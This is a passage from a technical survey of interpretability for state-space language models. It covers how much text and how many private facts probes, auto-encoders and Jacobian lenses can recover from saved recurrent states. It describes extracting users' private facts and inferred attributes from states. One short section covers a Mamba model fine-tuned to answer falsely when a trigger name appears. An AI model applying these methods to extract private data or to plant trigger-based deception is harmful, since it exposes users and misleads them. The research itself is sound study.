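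where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $a$ is 1 for a single query and about 1.25 for several. With 16 facts, 1,024 tokens and $M = 64$, the formula puts the embedding width needed for 99% accuracy on a single query at about 46. They also prove that for any model with a fixed-size state, the number of bits must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The simple circuit comes within a constant factor of this bound, so there is little room for a cleverer code that would pack in many more pairs.

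The full Mamba layer, with its gates and nonlinear functions, fitted the same curve once the researchers roughly halved $a$. They found that adjustment by trial and report the best of several training runs. In pretrained Mamba-2 language models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall also fell as the number of facts grew, and the model with the largest state kept the most. This supports the account of capacity, but it doesn't show that anyone can decode those models' states into a table.

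Decoding a language model's state would be harder for two reasons. First, the possible keys in the experiment were the vocabulary, but the later layers of a deep language model compute their keys from vectors that mix in the surrounding text, so no finite list covers them. Second, the update rule differs. Koren and colleagues' decoding applies to a memory that only adds, and they name DeltaNet as future work. The same procedure on a delta-rule state would return what the layer reads for each token at that moment. Recent pairs would be intact, but older ones would have been altered by every later write with an overlapping key.

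## How much of the earlier text can be rebuilt from a saved state, and what is lost?

Koren and colleagues needed a complete list of possible keys to decode the table. The deeper layers of a language model have no such list, so rebuilding the earlier text from their states requires another method. The text can provably be rebuilt in one idealised case, but trained language models only partly resemble it.

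### Rebuilding a signal from its coefficients

Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, treated memory as curve fitting. Their input is a single number $f(s)$ that varies over time, and the memory has room for $N$ numbers. At time $t$ these numbers are the coefficients of the best approximation to the whole curve so far, using a fixed family of shapes $p_n$ (polynomials such as a constant, a slope and a bend):

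$$c_n(t) = \int_0^t f(s)\, p_n(t,s)\, \omega(t,s)\, ds$$

The weighting $\omega$ sets how much accuracy each part of the past receives. For several weightings, Gu and colleagues proved that the coefficients follow a linear recurrence, so the memory can update them from the current input without keeping the signal. State-space layers grew out of this recurrence. To recover the past, an inspector adds the shapes back together:

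$$f(s) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} c_n(t)\, p_n(t,s) \qquad \text{for all } s \le t$$

Arangath Joseph, Haefeli and colleagues (2024), in *HiPPO-Prophecy*, state the condition for this equality, which is an infinitely large state.

Suppose the signal rises steadily from 0 to 1 between time 0 and time 1, with equal weight on every moment. The first two shapes are $1$ and $\sqrt{3}(2s-1)$, and their coefficients are 0.5 and about 0.289. The sum of the two weighted shapes is exactly $f(s) = s$. With only the first coefficient, the reconstruction is a flat line at 0.5, which preserves the signal's average but not its direction of change.

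A finite state can rebuild smooth signals well but does poorly on jagged ones. For signals with $k$ bounded derivatives, Arangath Joseph and colleagues show that the error in estimating the signal's current slope shrinks in proportion to $1/N^{k-2}$. Text is far from smooth, because consecutive tokens can have very different vectors. Recovering a signal would also give the inspector only one coordinate of those vectors, not words.

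Gating gives up more. Gu and colleagues show that with a single coefficient and an exponentially fading weighting, the recurrence becomes

$$c \leftarrow (1-\Delta)\,c + \Delta f$$

which is a gated recurrent unit if the network computes $\Delta$ from its input and state. With $\Delta = 0.5$ and a state that starts at zero, the inputs 2 then 0 leave the state at 0.5, and so do the inputs 0 then 1. The final number can't distinguish the two histories.

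Mamba falls between the two cases. First-generation Mamba models keep 16 numbers per channel, each with its own decay factor, while the Mamba-2 models discussed below keep 128 per channel, with a single decay factor for each head. Neither generation couples the coefficients as HiPPO's recurrence does. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) suspect that the lack of coupling causes much of the loss of long-range memory. They prove that if every decay factor in a layer lies strictly between 0 and 1, the influence of an input on the layer's output shrinks at least exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the largest factor. If that factor is 0.999, the bound halves about every 690 tokens.

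### Memories built to be readable

Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, tried to give HiPPO the selective abilities of modern state-space models while keeping its readable coefficients. In the variant they call Salience HiPPO, a small network computes a positive number $g(t)$ that speeds up or slows down the whole update:

$$\dot{c}(t) = g(t)\,[A\,c(t) + B f(t)]$$

A high $g$ makes an input occupy more of the memory, as though that moment had lasted longer. Anyone who has recorded $g$ can calculate how much weight the state gives each past moment. On a task that required copying a few useful tokens from among fillers, these weights were high for the useful tokens and low for the fillers. The variant with input-dependent gates scored 100%, while S4D, a state-space model without them, scored 81.0% at a similar size and 96.9% with a second layer.

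A second variant, Associative Memory HiPPO, stores values at addresses between 0 and 1. Polynomial coefficients describe a curve over these addresses, and each write changes the curve so that it passes through the new value at the chosen address. An inspector can plot the curve before and after a write. This variant also scored 100% on its target task, recalling what was last paired with a given token, while the baselines scored about a third. Goffinet and colleagues found that transformers needed particular design choices to learn this task, so the gap is partly due to the baselines being small and plain.

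Of the other three variants, one makes interactions between pairs of past inputs explicit, and another keeps a single state that an inspector can query over time spans differing by more than a thousandfold. The third shows how the training objective affects what a memory retains. When Goffinet and colleagues fitted a memory to forecast only a short distance ahead, it preserved fine detail from the recent past, but when they fitted it to forecast further ahead, it kept smoother structure from further back. Language models are trained to predict the next token, which may be one reason they lose distant detail.

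The readable versions are worse than Mamba at predicting language. On Wikipedia text, predicted character by character, Mamba reached a perplexity of 5.54 (lower is better), compared with 6.80 for plain HiPPO with a small neural network reading its state, 7.52 for Salience HiPPO and 20.41 for Associative Memory HiPPO. Goffinet and colleagues suggest placing readable components inside a more powerful model, but leave that to future work.

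### How much text could the numbers hold?

Fu and colleagues report that the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-2B has 4,718,592 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is about 75 million bits. Picking one entry from a vocabulary of 262,144 takes 18 bits, so the state has room for about 4.2 million tokens, or around 3 million English words. By this count, the state's size would not explain the loss of a shorter text.

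Assuming 18 bits is conservative, since predictable text compresses well, but assuming 16 usable bits per number is generous. Haller and colleagues found that a larger Qwen3.5 model still worked fairly well with its recurrent state stored at four bits per number. At that precision, the 2B model's state would have room for about a million tokens.

Raw size therefore does not limit recall over a few thousand tokens. The ceiling assumes an ideal code that uses every bit, but a recurrent layer can only add outer products, scale them down and, in some designs, correct them. Crosstalk between the stored pairs begins long before the state reaches that ceiling. Recall depends on what the layer wrote, how much of it has decayed and what the layer has added since.

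### Rebuilding text from Mamba's state

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, measured how much text they could recover. An auto-encoder pairs a network that compresses an input with one that reconstructs it from the compressed form. They used pretrained Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters as the compressors and froze their weights, so the experiment tested what an ordinary language model stores.

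After the model read a passage, the researchers kept only the final recurrent and convolution states from every layer. They loaded these states into a second copy of the model and trained that copy as a decoder to write out the passage token by token. They trained a separate decoder for each of seven passage lengths, from 4 to 256 tokens.

They scored the results with ROUGE F1, which measures overlap between the original and the reconstruction from 0 to 100. The smallest model scored 98.6 on 4-token passages. Its scores began to fall at 16 tokens, reaching 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. By the same bit count as above, its saved states have room for about 655,000 tokens, so the decoder was losing accuracy on passages that would fill less than 0.1% of that space. Larger models generally did better on long passages, although the 790-million-parameter model beat the 1.4-billion-parameter model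 at 64 and 256 tokens.

The losses depended heavily on the kind of text. These are the smallest model's scores at 256 tokens:

| Text | ROUGE F1 |
|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 69.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
| The same tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Random number tokens | 0.5 |

At 4 tokens, the mathematics problems and both sets of tweets scored above 99.

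Hossain and colleagues also calculated an omission rate, the share of a token's occurrences in the original that are missing from the reconstruction. On news articles, numbers had the highest rate of any part of speech, at 50.8% for the smallest model and 22.7% for the largest. Among names, those of organisations had the highest rate, at 35.8% and 12.3%. When the smallest model's decoder got a number in a news article wrong, the error averaged 8.4 times the true number. Another test used text made of a single token repeated many times. The decoder nearly always produced the right token, but beyond four repetitions it usually lost the count and kept writing until it reached the length limit.

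The researchers link these losses to rarity in the training text. In a sample of Mamba's training text, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, compared with about 16,000 times for each determiner, such as "the". Omission rates were also higher for passages that the model predicted less well.

The decoder complicates this explanation because it is a language model. It can guess predictable words that the state doesn't contain, which makes common words look better preserved than they are, but it can't guess a phone number. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that it can also miss information the state does contain. This may partly explain the near-zero score on random numbers, since the decoder was trained on ordinary text. Omission rates also ignore word order, so a token that reappears in the wrong place counts as kept.

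The paper is inconsistent about where in a passage errors are most common. According to its text, tokens at the start go missing up to six times as often as those at the end, but according to the caption of the plot of errors by position, later positions have more errors. The two claims could be based on different measures, since one early mistake by the decoder can cause errors at every position after it.

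### Gone, or out of reach?

When a model fails to recall a fact, the fact may never have entered the state, or it may have decayed or been obscured by later writes. It may also still be in the state, but in a form that the model's query doesn't retrieve.

*ReaDy* (2026) is a paper on giving a small drafting model access to a larger model's recurrent states. It proves that a fixed memory matrix's outputs for several queries determine its output for a new query only if the new query is a linear combination of the old ones. With two-dimensional keys, for example, the output for $(1, 0)$ does not determine the output for $(0, 1)$. For a head with 128-dimensional keys, determining the whole matrix takes 128 linearly independent queries. A model that answers a hundred questions without revealing a fact may therefore still have that fact in its state.

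*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports that in four Mamba checkpoints, reading the state recovered intermediate content better than reading the residual stream on at least four of six task families. Fu and colleagues trained probes on a state soon after it had absorbed private facts. After further public dialogue, they could still infer the facts using the same probes without retraining.

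Decay can make content unrecoverable because the numbers have limited precision. In a common 16-bit format with 11 significant bits, a contribution smaller than about one two-thousandth of an entry falls below the entry's rounding error. At a constant decay of 0.99 per token, a write shrinks to that level after about 760 tokens if new writes keep the entry at roughly the same size. An inspector who knows the key can detect somewhat fainter traces by averaging over many entries, but not arbitrarily faint ones.

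Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, ran a test in which the size of the state could hardly matter. They gave a model a person's name, then a synthetic phonebook, and then asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the model could in principle store only that person's ten random digits, about 33 bits. They tested two Mamba-2 models without attention layers: an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and Codestral Mamba, a code-focused model with 7.3 billion parameters. Accuracy fell as the phonebook grew, even though a single layer's state in each model has 1,048,576 numbers.

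The researchers then put the word "target" in front of the right entry, which added at most two tokens. This more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy on long phonebooks. The flag added no information that the model couldn't have worked out from the name, so the difficulty was recognising the entry in time.

To see whether the answer had reached the state, they replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained a linear probe on each layer's complete state. When the entry was flagged, the profession was easier to decode and could be decoded from earlier layers. They then changed the gate $\Delta_t$. A large value writes the current token strongly and erases much of the old state, while a small value leaves the state nearly unchanged. When they ran the model on the unflagged phonebook but gave the phone number's ten digit tokens the gate values from the flagged run, accuracy rose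 almost to the flagged level. The reverse swap lowered it to the unflagged level. Multiplying the gates on those ten tokens by a large enough constant made recall nearly perfect.

The model could therefore retrieve the number whenever it had written the digits strongly enough. Most of the forgetting in this test happened during writing. A faint trace of the digits may have remained, but changing the final memory query would probably have helped little.

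Yarden and colleagues traced the weak writes to how late in the network the relevant information appears. Each layer computes its gate from the current token's vector alone, so that vector must already encode that the entry matters. A probe could pick out the target entry from this vector after one or two layers with the flag, but only after nearly ten without it. The gates took roughly ten more layers to reflect the difference fully. When the researchers corrected the gates cumulatively, one layer at a time, the gains came mostly in the early and middle layers, where the unflagged gates hadn't yet caught up.

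The researchers knew in advance which tokens to boost, so their intervention shows where the fault is but not how to fix it. They tested only two Mamba-2 models on synthetic lists, which also limits how far the finding generalizes. When the question comes after the text, a model has no information about what to keep as it reads, and limited capacity may matter more.

### The first and last items in a list

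Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues studied that second situation, where the question comes at the end, in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025). They gave Falcon Mamba 7B, a language model without attention layers, lists of 8 to 128 short statements such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked it to complete one of them. Recall was best for statements near the start and end of the list and worst in the middle. Psychologists find the same two advantages in human memory and call them primacy and recency.

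To explain primacy, the researchers looked for channels that forget slowly. They multiplied each channel's decay factors from the second token to the end of the list, and selected channels in which more than 70% of the state numbers would keep at least 70% of their initial value. These channels clustered in certain layers, especially layer 17. When they set these channels' decay factors to zero during the first statement, recall of that statement dropped sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect.

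This shows that the first statement depends on the slow channels, but not why it is recalled better than the middle ones. Middle statements have had less time to decay in the same channels, so something other than decay must favour the beginning of the list. One clue is that starting layer 31 from random numbers instead of zeros improved recall of the middle statements. The intervention couldn't show whether the slow channels also hold middle statements, because it acted on the state before they arrived.

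The recency effect is easier to explain, since recent writes have decayed less. When the researchers inserted random tokens between the list and the question, recall fell at every position, but most for the recent items.

Recall of the middle fell further when every statement used the same verb than when the verbs varied. Airlangga and colleagues found that the average gate value was smaller in sequences that repeated a token often, which under Mamba's update rule means slower forgetting and weaker writing. Earlier tokens also contributed less to the final state in those sequences, as weak writing would predict. These measurements conflict with the paper's own explanation, given in several places, that the drop in recall comes from faster forgetting.

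On this reading, the result agrees with Yarden and colleagues, because in both experiments items are lost when the gate is too small as they arrive. A phonebook repeats one format hundreds of times, so repetition might be lowering the gates there too, although Yarden and colleagues didn't test that. Weaker writes to the state under repetition could also help explain primacy, since the first few statements arrive before any pattern is established.

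The two explanations differ over what happens after the write. Airlangga and colleagues give decay a large role, while Yarden and colleagues show experimentally that a strong enough write can survive a long list. The evidence on primacy from longer texts also differs. Wang and colleagues hid a statement at various points in long documents and asked Codestral Mamba to retrieve it. Its accuracy dropped towards the beginning of the document, while Mistral-7B, a transformer, did about equally well at every position.

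Length may account for the difference. To keep 70% of a value over 32 tokens, roughly the length of the shortest lists, a channel needs an average decay factor of about 0.989 per token. Over 512 tokens, the length of the longest lists, it needs 0.9993, and over 100,000 tokens it needs 0.999996, so channels that preserve the start of a short list may lose the start of a long document.

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by raising the gates on a few statements in the middle of Airlangga and colleagues' lists and leaving the rest of the run unchanged. If recall of those statements recovered, weak writing would be the main cause of the dip. If it didn't, decay or crosstalk would be more likely. Neither paper reports this experiment.

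## Which facts and concepts can probes and lenses read from a state?

Inspectors often need only one piece of information from a state, not the whole text. A privacy auditor may want to know whether the state reveals a particular fact, and a researcher may want to know whether the model has worked out a name that the text never mentions. For such questions, researchers use probes, which predict one property chosen in advance, and lenses, which use the model's own slow weights to translate a state into a ranked list of words.

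### Controls for a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the model on texts with known labels, save a state from each, and fit a classifier that maps states to labels. With 8,192 numbers for each of 384 people, for example, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels, even a random one. Its accuracy on the training texts therefore means little, so researchers test the probe on people it has not seen. They also word the test facts differently, because the probe may have learned traces of particular phrases.

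A private fact read late in a conversation needs a further check, because the public turns may have revealed it. To test this, researchers build a matched history, a second conversation with the same public turns but different private facts. If the probe still picks the original facts for the matched history, it must be using the public text.

A probe that passes these tests still doesn't show that the model uses the information. Yarden and colleagues therefore treat their probes' accuracy as correlational evidence and base their causal claims on experiments in which they changed the model's gates.

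### Private facts in Qwen and Granite

Fu and colleagues used all of these controls on two hybrid models, Qwen3.5-2B and Granite-4.0-H-350M. Each Qwen conversation gave facts about an invented person, including a private condition and a vault word, each with four possible values. It also set rules for answering three commands (PING, STATUS and VERIFY), with four possible replies to each. The researchers saved the recurrent state after a fixed public exchange, before anyone had asked about the facts or issued a command. They trained linear classifiers on the states for 384 people and tested them on the states for 128 others, then repeated the procedure with a second random seed.

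The classifiers used 8,192 numbers, or 0.174% of the state. The researchers converted each number to an eight-bit code and gave the classifiers only the count of ones in that code, so the value 1 became 3 and the value 2 became 1. This imitates an observer with limited access to the state, so fuller access would probably reveal more.

| Prediction for Qwen3.5-2B | Guessing | First run | Second run |
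|---|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 25% | 83.6% | 89.1% |
| Vault word | 25% | 43.0% | 33.6% |
| Reply to PING | 25% | 50.0% | 47.7% |
| Reply to STATUS | 25% | 43.0% | 43.8% |
| Reply to VERIFY | 25% | 35.2% | 40.6% |
| Condition and vault word together | 6.25% | 36.7% | 29.7% |
| All three replies together | 1.6% | 7.8% | 10.2% |

The condition was far easier to read than the vault word. In the second run, the probe picked the right vault word for 43 of 128 people, compared with 32 expected from guessing. The accuracy for both facts together is close to the product of the separate accuracies (0.836 × 0.430 is 0.36), so the probe's mistakes on one fact seem unrelated to its mistakes on the other. The low accuracy on the vault word limits how often an observer gets both facts right.

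In the smaller Granite test, the probe was trained on 96 people and tested on 32 others. Using a random sample of 8,192 numbers, 0.149% of the state, it scored 68.8% and 82.8% on the condition in two runs, and 100% on a response rule in both. The probe may have scored 100% by reading the model's chosen reply, because the researchers saved Granite's state after the user had issued the command and before the model replied. The location of the information fits this explanation. When the researchers let the training data pick the 32 most informative numbers for the rule, 24 of them in one run and 21 in the other came from the last two recurrent layers, close to the output. The 32 numbers for the condition came from 14 different layers in the first run.

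An observer who can choose which numbers to record needs very few of them, since 32 were enough to identify the condition 75.0% of the time in both runs. Random errors in the readings reduced the probe's accuracy gradually. After the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 2 to counts that range from 0 to 8, rule accuracy was still about 70%, while condition accuracy fell to between 36.9% and 41.7%.

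### After the topic changes

To see how long the facts stayed readable, Fu and colleagues continued the Qwen conversations with public dialogue. They applied the original probe, without retraining, after 4, 12 and 24 public turns. After 24 turns, the probe still identified the condition for 42.2% of 128 new people, against 21.1% for matched histories. The figures for response rules were 45.3% and 25.8%. The matched histories had the same number of tokens as the originals, so length can't explain the gap.

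The condition was much easier to read at the start. Some of the information may have decayed, or later writes may have changed it into a form that the old probe couldn't decode. A probe trained on the later states might have decoded it better.

By that point the conversations were about 947 tokens long. At a constant decay of 0.99 per token, almost nothing written at the start would remain. Some heads must therefore forget much more slowly, or else the model keeps writing the facts to the state again. This rewriting is possible in a hybrid because the attention cache still holds the private text, and the attention layers can pass it to the recurrent layers above them. The experiment shows that the facts could be read from the state after 24 turns, but not that the state alone had preserved them.

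### Moving a rule from one conversation to another

Fu and colleagues used state transplantation to test whether the model uses what its state contains. They ran it on 384 ordered pairs of conversations with different VERIFY rules. In each pair, the source conversation received the donor conversation's recurrent matrices and kept its own attention cache.

They then compared the logits, the model's raw scores for candidate tokens before the softmax, of the reply that the donor's rule required and the reply that the source's rule required. The transplant moved the difference towards the donor's reply in all 384 pairs, by 1.81 on average. A shift of that size multiplies the odds of the donor's reply relative to the source's by about six. Copying a conversation's state onto itself changed nothing.

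| Replaced in Qwen3.5-2B | Mean shift in logits | Pairs that shifted towards the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (state copied onto itself) | 0.000 | 0 of 384 |
| All recurrent matrices | 1.811 | 384 of 384 |
| Matrices of the last six recurrent layers | 1.756 | 384 of 384 |
| All recurrent matrices and the convolution state | 1.811 | 384 of 384 |

The last six of the 18 recurrent layers accounted for almost the whole effect. The mean shift fell from 2.28 logits with no public turns in between to 1.59 after 24. In Granite, 96 transplants made after the command had a larger effect, 7.47 logits, which is consistent with a state that already contains the reply. Adding the convolution state raised the shift to 9.56.

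These shifts need not change the model's final answer, since the attention cache still carried the source's rule. The shifts do show that the recurrent matrices carry information about the rule that affects the reply. (A later section takes up how hybrids divide such work between the two kinds of memory.)

### Attributes of the writer

The researchers also tried to predict attributes that a person might never state. They had Qwen3.5-2B read 7,823 comments by 300 synthetic authors from the public SynthPAI dataset, without the profile labels that the dataset includes for each author. Using 8,192 raw numbers from each state, a probe estimated the ages of authors it had not been trained on with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age of the training authors. The probe came within five years for 47.7% of the authors, against 24.0% for the median.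 It was closer than the median for 216 authors and further off for 84.

Sex, relationship status and education could also be predicted more accurately than by always guessing the most common value in the training data. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models inferred such attributes directly from people's writing, so the comments themselves contain the clues. The new risk is that someone who obtains the state can infer these attributes without seeing the comments. Synthetic authors may express their age more consistently than real people do, so the error in predicting age could be larger in practice.

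In further experiments, Fu and colleagues recovered some private information from the electrical power that hardware drew while running the model.

Each of these probes needed a label chosen in advance. The researchers already knew that each conversation contained a condition with four possible values, and they had hundreds of examples of each value. A probe for age will not reveal that the state also contains an address. Someone who doesn't know what to look for needs a method that starts from the state and identifies its contents.

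### Earlier work on recurrent models

The simplest such method for language models is the logit lens. It takes the residual stream partway through the model, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final step, which converts a vector into a score for every vocabulary token. The tuned lens improves on this by adding a small correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix and an added vector, trained to make the early prediction match the model's final one.

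In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested the tuned lens on Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on a 3-billion-parameter model from RWKV, another family of recurrent models. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly returned the input token. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so a vector that has barely changed decodes to the token it came from.

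Paulo and colleagues also tested whether probes can recover the correct answer from a model that gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba on eleven kinds of question to give true answers when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and false answers when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob, using only questions on which the Alice and Bob answers differ. They scored the probes by AUROC, where 1 means that the probe's output always matches the true answer, 0 that it always matches Bob's answer, and 0.5 that it does not distinguish between them.

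A probe based on the difference between the average vectors for true and false answers scored 0.78, compared with 0.75 for a transformer with about 3 billion parameters. For addition, the probe scored 0.73, while the model's own answers in Bob's prompts scored 0.31, so they leaned towards the false answer. The probe did no better than guessing on modular arithmetic and squaring, so its average doesn't show the large differences between subjects.

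These probes and lenses all read the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues used the recurrent state only to steer the models, and suggested that future work could extract predictions or hidden knowledge from it.

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, likewise studied the outputs of layers rather than the recurrent state. To avoid the weaknesses of trained classifiers, they grouped the vectors into clusters that each had a single label, then classified new examples by the nearest cluster. A state-space model trained on code represented syntax better than a transformer of similar size trained on the same amount of data, but it represented syntax less well after they fine-tuned it to infer variable types. Results like these show what a layer passes upwards at one token, but the memory state may hold something else.

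### A lens made from derivatives

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer early and hide the steps in between, because it is trained to match the final output. On a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. Their own method, the Jacobian lens, showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

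The Jacobian lens asks how a small change to an internal vector would change the model's output now and at later tokens. A Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one derivative for each pair of input and output coordinates. For the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the lens is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

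where the average runs over positions $t$, later positions $t' \ge t$ and about a thousand passages of ordinary text. The average matters because a derivative from a single passage mixes two things, the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and the use it makes of the concept in that passage. Averaging keeps the first. To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$, then apply the model's own final normalisation and its conversion to token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the vector tends to make the model say.

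Researchers at Fin AI Research adapted the method to recurrent states in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. They flatten the state $s_{\ell,t}$ of a Mamba layer into one long vector and differentiate the sum of the final vectors, $Z = \sum_u z_u$, where $z_u$ is the residual stream after the last layer at position $u$. The full-path lens counts every route from the state to the output:

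$$J^{\text{full}}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

A change to the state affects what the layer outputs at the current token, and it also persists in the state and affects what the layer outputs later. The readout-only lens leaves out this second route. It takes the layer's immediate output $y_{\ell,t}$ and the matrix $C_{\ell,t}$ that reads it from the state:

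$$J^{\text{read}}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial y_{\ell,t}}\, C_{\ell,t}\right]$$

In a simple example, a layer reads two numbers from its state, each with a strength of 2, and later layers pass the result on unchanged. The first number halves at each token, and the second shrinks by a tenth. The readout-only lens gives each number a weight of 2. Over a long passage, the full-path lens gives the first a weight of $2 + 1 + 0.5 + \dots = 4$ and the second a weight of 20, because the second decays more slowly and so has more influence on later outputs.

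The researchers fitted the lenses on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut to 128 tokens, and excluded the first 16 positions and the last one. Fitting requires no concept labels because the derivatives come from the frozen model. The passages are too short for the fit to measure how a state affects the output hundreds of tokens later.

The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single vocabulary token. It has no direction for a phone number or for a full name that the model splits into several tokens, so it would miss much of the private information that a probe might target.

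### What the lens recovers from Mamba-2

To test a lens, the researchers used six sets of prompts from Gurnee and colleagues, in which the answer depends on a known intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the expected next word. For each prompt they recorded the best rank the concept reached at any layer, then combined the ranks into a score. A concept that always ranks first scores 1, one that always ranks tenth scores about 0.5, and one that never reaches the top hundred scores 0.

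The table gives scores for a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters. As a control, the researchers shuffled the state's coordinates before applying the state lens. Shuffling keeps the same numbers but breaks their connection to the lens, so the control shows how often the right word would appear by chance.

| Prompt set | Logit lens on residual stream | Jacobian lens on residual stream | Full-path lens on state | State lens, coordinates shuffled |
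|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with two steps | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.040 |

The state lens beat both readings of the residual stream on every set. Its margin over the residual Jacobian lens is largest for order of operations and typo correction, but the residual Jacobian lens is a weak baseline on order of operations. The simpler logit lens did much better there, and the tuned lens, the best reading of the residual stream, scored 0.666, about 0.13 below the state lens. The gain on typo correction holds against all three residual-stream lenses. On poetry, the state lens scored only 0.101, and half of that remained after shuffling, so it found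 little.

Scaling the two Jacobian readings to the same length and adding them gave the best score on five of the six sets. The sum scored 0.679 on two-step questions, which suggests that the state and the residual stream reveal partly different concepts. In three other checkpoints, a Mamba-1 and two Mamba-3 models, the state lens beat the residual Jacobian lens on four or five sets. This comparison favours the state lens because the researchers used whichever version of it scored best on each set.

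The concepts usually became readable at earlier layers in the state than in the residual stream, though not for typo correction. In Mamba-2, the state lens still scored higher when the researchers restricted both readings to the middle layers, with 0.589 on order of operations against 0.266 for the residual stream.

### Concepts and words that stay readable

A concept can stay readable in the state while it disappears from the residual stream. Mamba-2 correctly completed the sentence "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with" with "Canada". Although the sentence never names Seattle, the state lens at layer 28 ranked "Seattle" first from the end of the word "Needle" to the final token. In the residual stream, "Seattle" was readable at "Needle", fell out of the top hundred at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and returned to first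 place at the final token.

The question depends only on Washington, the state, so a lasting "Seattle" may be an association with the landmark that the model never needed for its answer. By contrast, in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared late in the residual stream but never entered the state lens's top hundred. Mamba-2 still answered correctly with the month's number, 5. The researchers selected both examples, so the examples show only that such patterns occur.

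A more systematic test used lists of 80 words, such as names of countries, people and cities. After each word, the researchers counted how many earlier words from the list appeared in the lens's top five at any layer. The count can exceed five because different layers can show different words. The table gives averages over the last quarter of the list.

| Model | Reading | Layers with a lens | Earlier words readable |
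|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 2.8 billion parameters | State | 63 | 7.5 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion parameters | State | 63 | 6.7 |
| Mamba-3, 1.5 billion parameters | State | 23 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid | State | 23 | 3.1 |
| Pythia, a transformer with 2.8 billion parameters | Residual stream | 31 | 2.1 |

The count depends heavily on the number of layers covered. Covering only 23 layers lowered Mamba-2's count from 6.7 to 3.1. Pythia had about half as many layers to read as Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which accounts for some of its lower count. But Mamba-3 reached 5.9 with fewer layers than Pythia, so the number of layers can't explain the whole gap. Pythia also stores earlier words in its attention cache, which the residual lens doesn't read.

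The counts may include some words that matched by chance. A model partway through a list of countries tends to predict more countries, and some of those will already have appeared. The researchers saved only the counts, not the words the lens named. A second method, which expresses the translated state as a combination of up to 25 word directions, found about 18.7 earlier words in Mamba-1 and 18.6 in Mamba-2. Neither test asked the models to recall the list, so neither measures how much of it they could have used.

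Reading and use came apart in another experiment on Mamba-2. The researchers removed up to ten of the word directions that the lens found in the state at each position in the middle layers, and all 37 answers that had been correct before the change stayed correct. (Edits made with lens directions had larger effects in other settings, which a later section covers.)

The pure Mamba models in these lens tests have between 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, and the researchers say that larger ones would allow a better comparison with current transformers. Yarden and colleagues probed larger models, but only for one profession out of 20. For Nemotron-3.5 (30 billion parameters, about 3 billion used per token), adding the state reading to the residual reading improved the score on four of the six prompt sets. That reading still left out the attention cache, where a hybrid model may store much of the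 information from its input.

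## How can an output be traced back to the earlier words that caused it?

A lens can show that a state contains "Seattle", but not which earlier words put it there or whether a later answer depended on them. Attribution methods divide the output among the earlier tokens, giving each one a score. For a single recurrent layer, this division follows directly from the update equations.

### Unrolling the recurrence

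Mamba updates its state by $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ and outputs $y_t = C_t h_t$. If the state starts at zero, substituting each step into the next gives

$$h_1 = B_1x_1, \quad h_2 = A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2, \quad h_3 = A_3A_2B_1x_1 + A_3B_2x_2 + B_3x_3$$

Each input keeps a term of its own, which the decay factors of all later tokens shrink. Reading the state at position $i$ gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\Big) B_j$$

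Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, called these weights hidden attention because row $i$ of the matrix $\alpha$ shows how much each earlier token contributes to output $i$, like a row of attention weights in a transformer. Later papers call them implicit attention.

The table shows a layer with one channel, a state of one number, and a read gate $C_3$ equal to 1. The last two rows follow from the first three.

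| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
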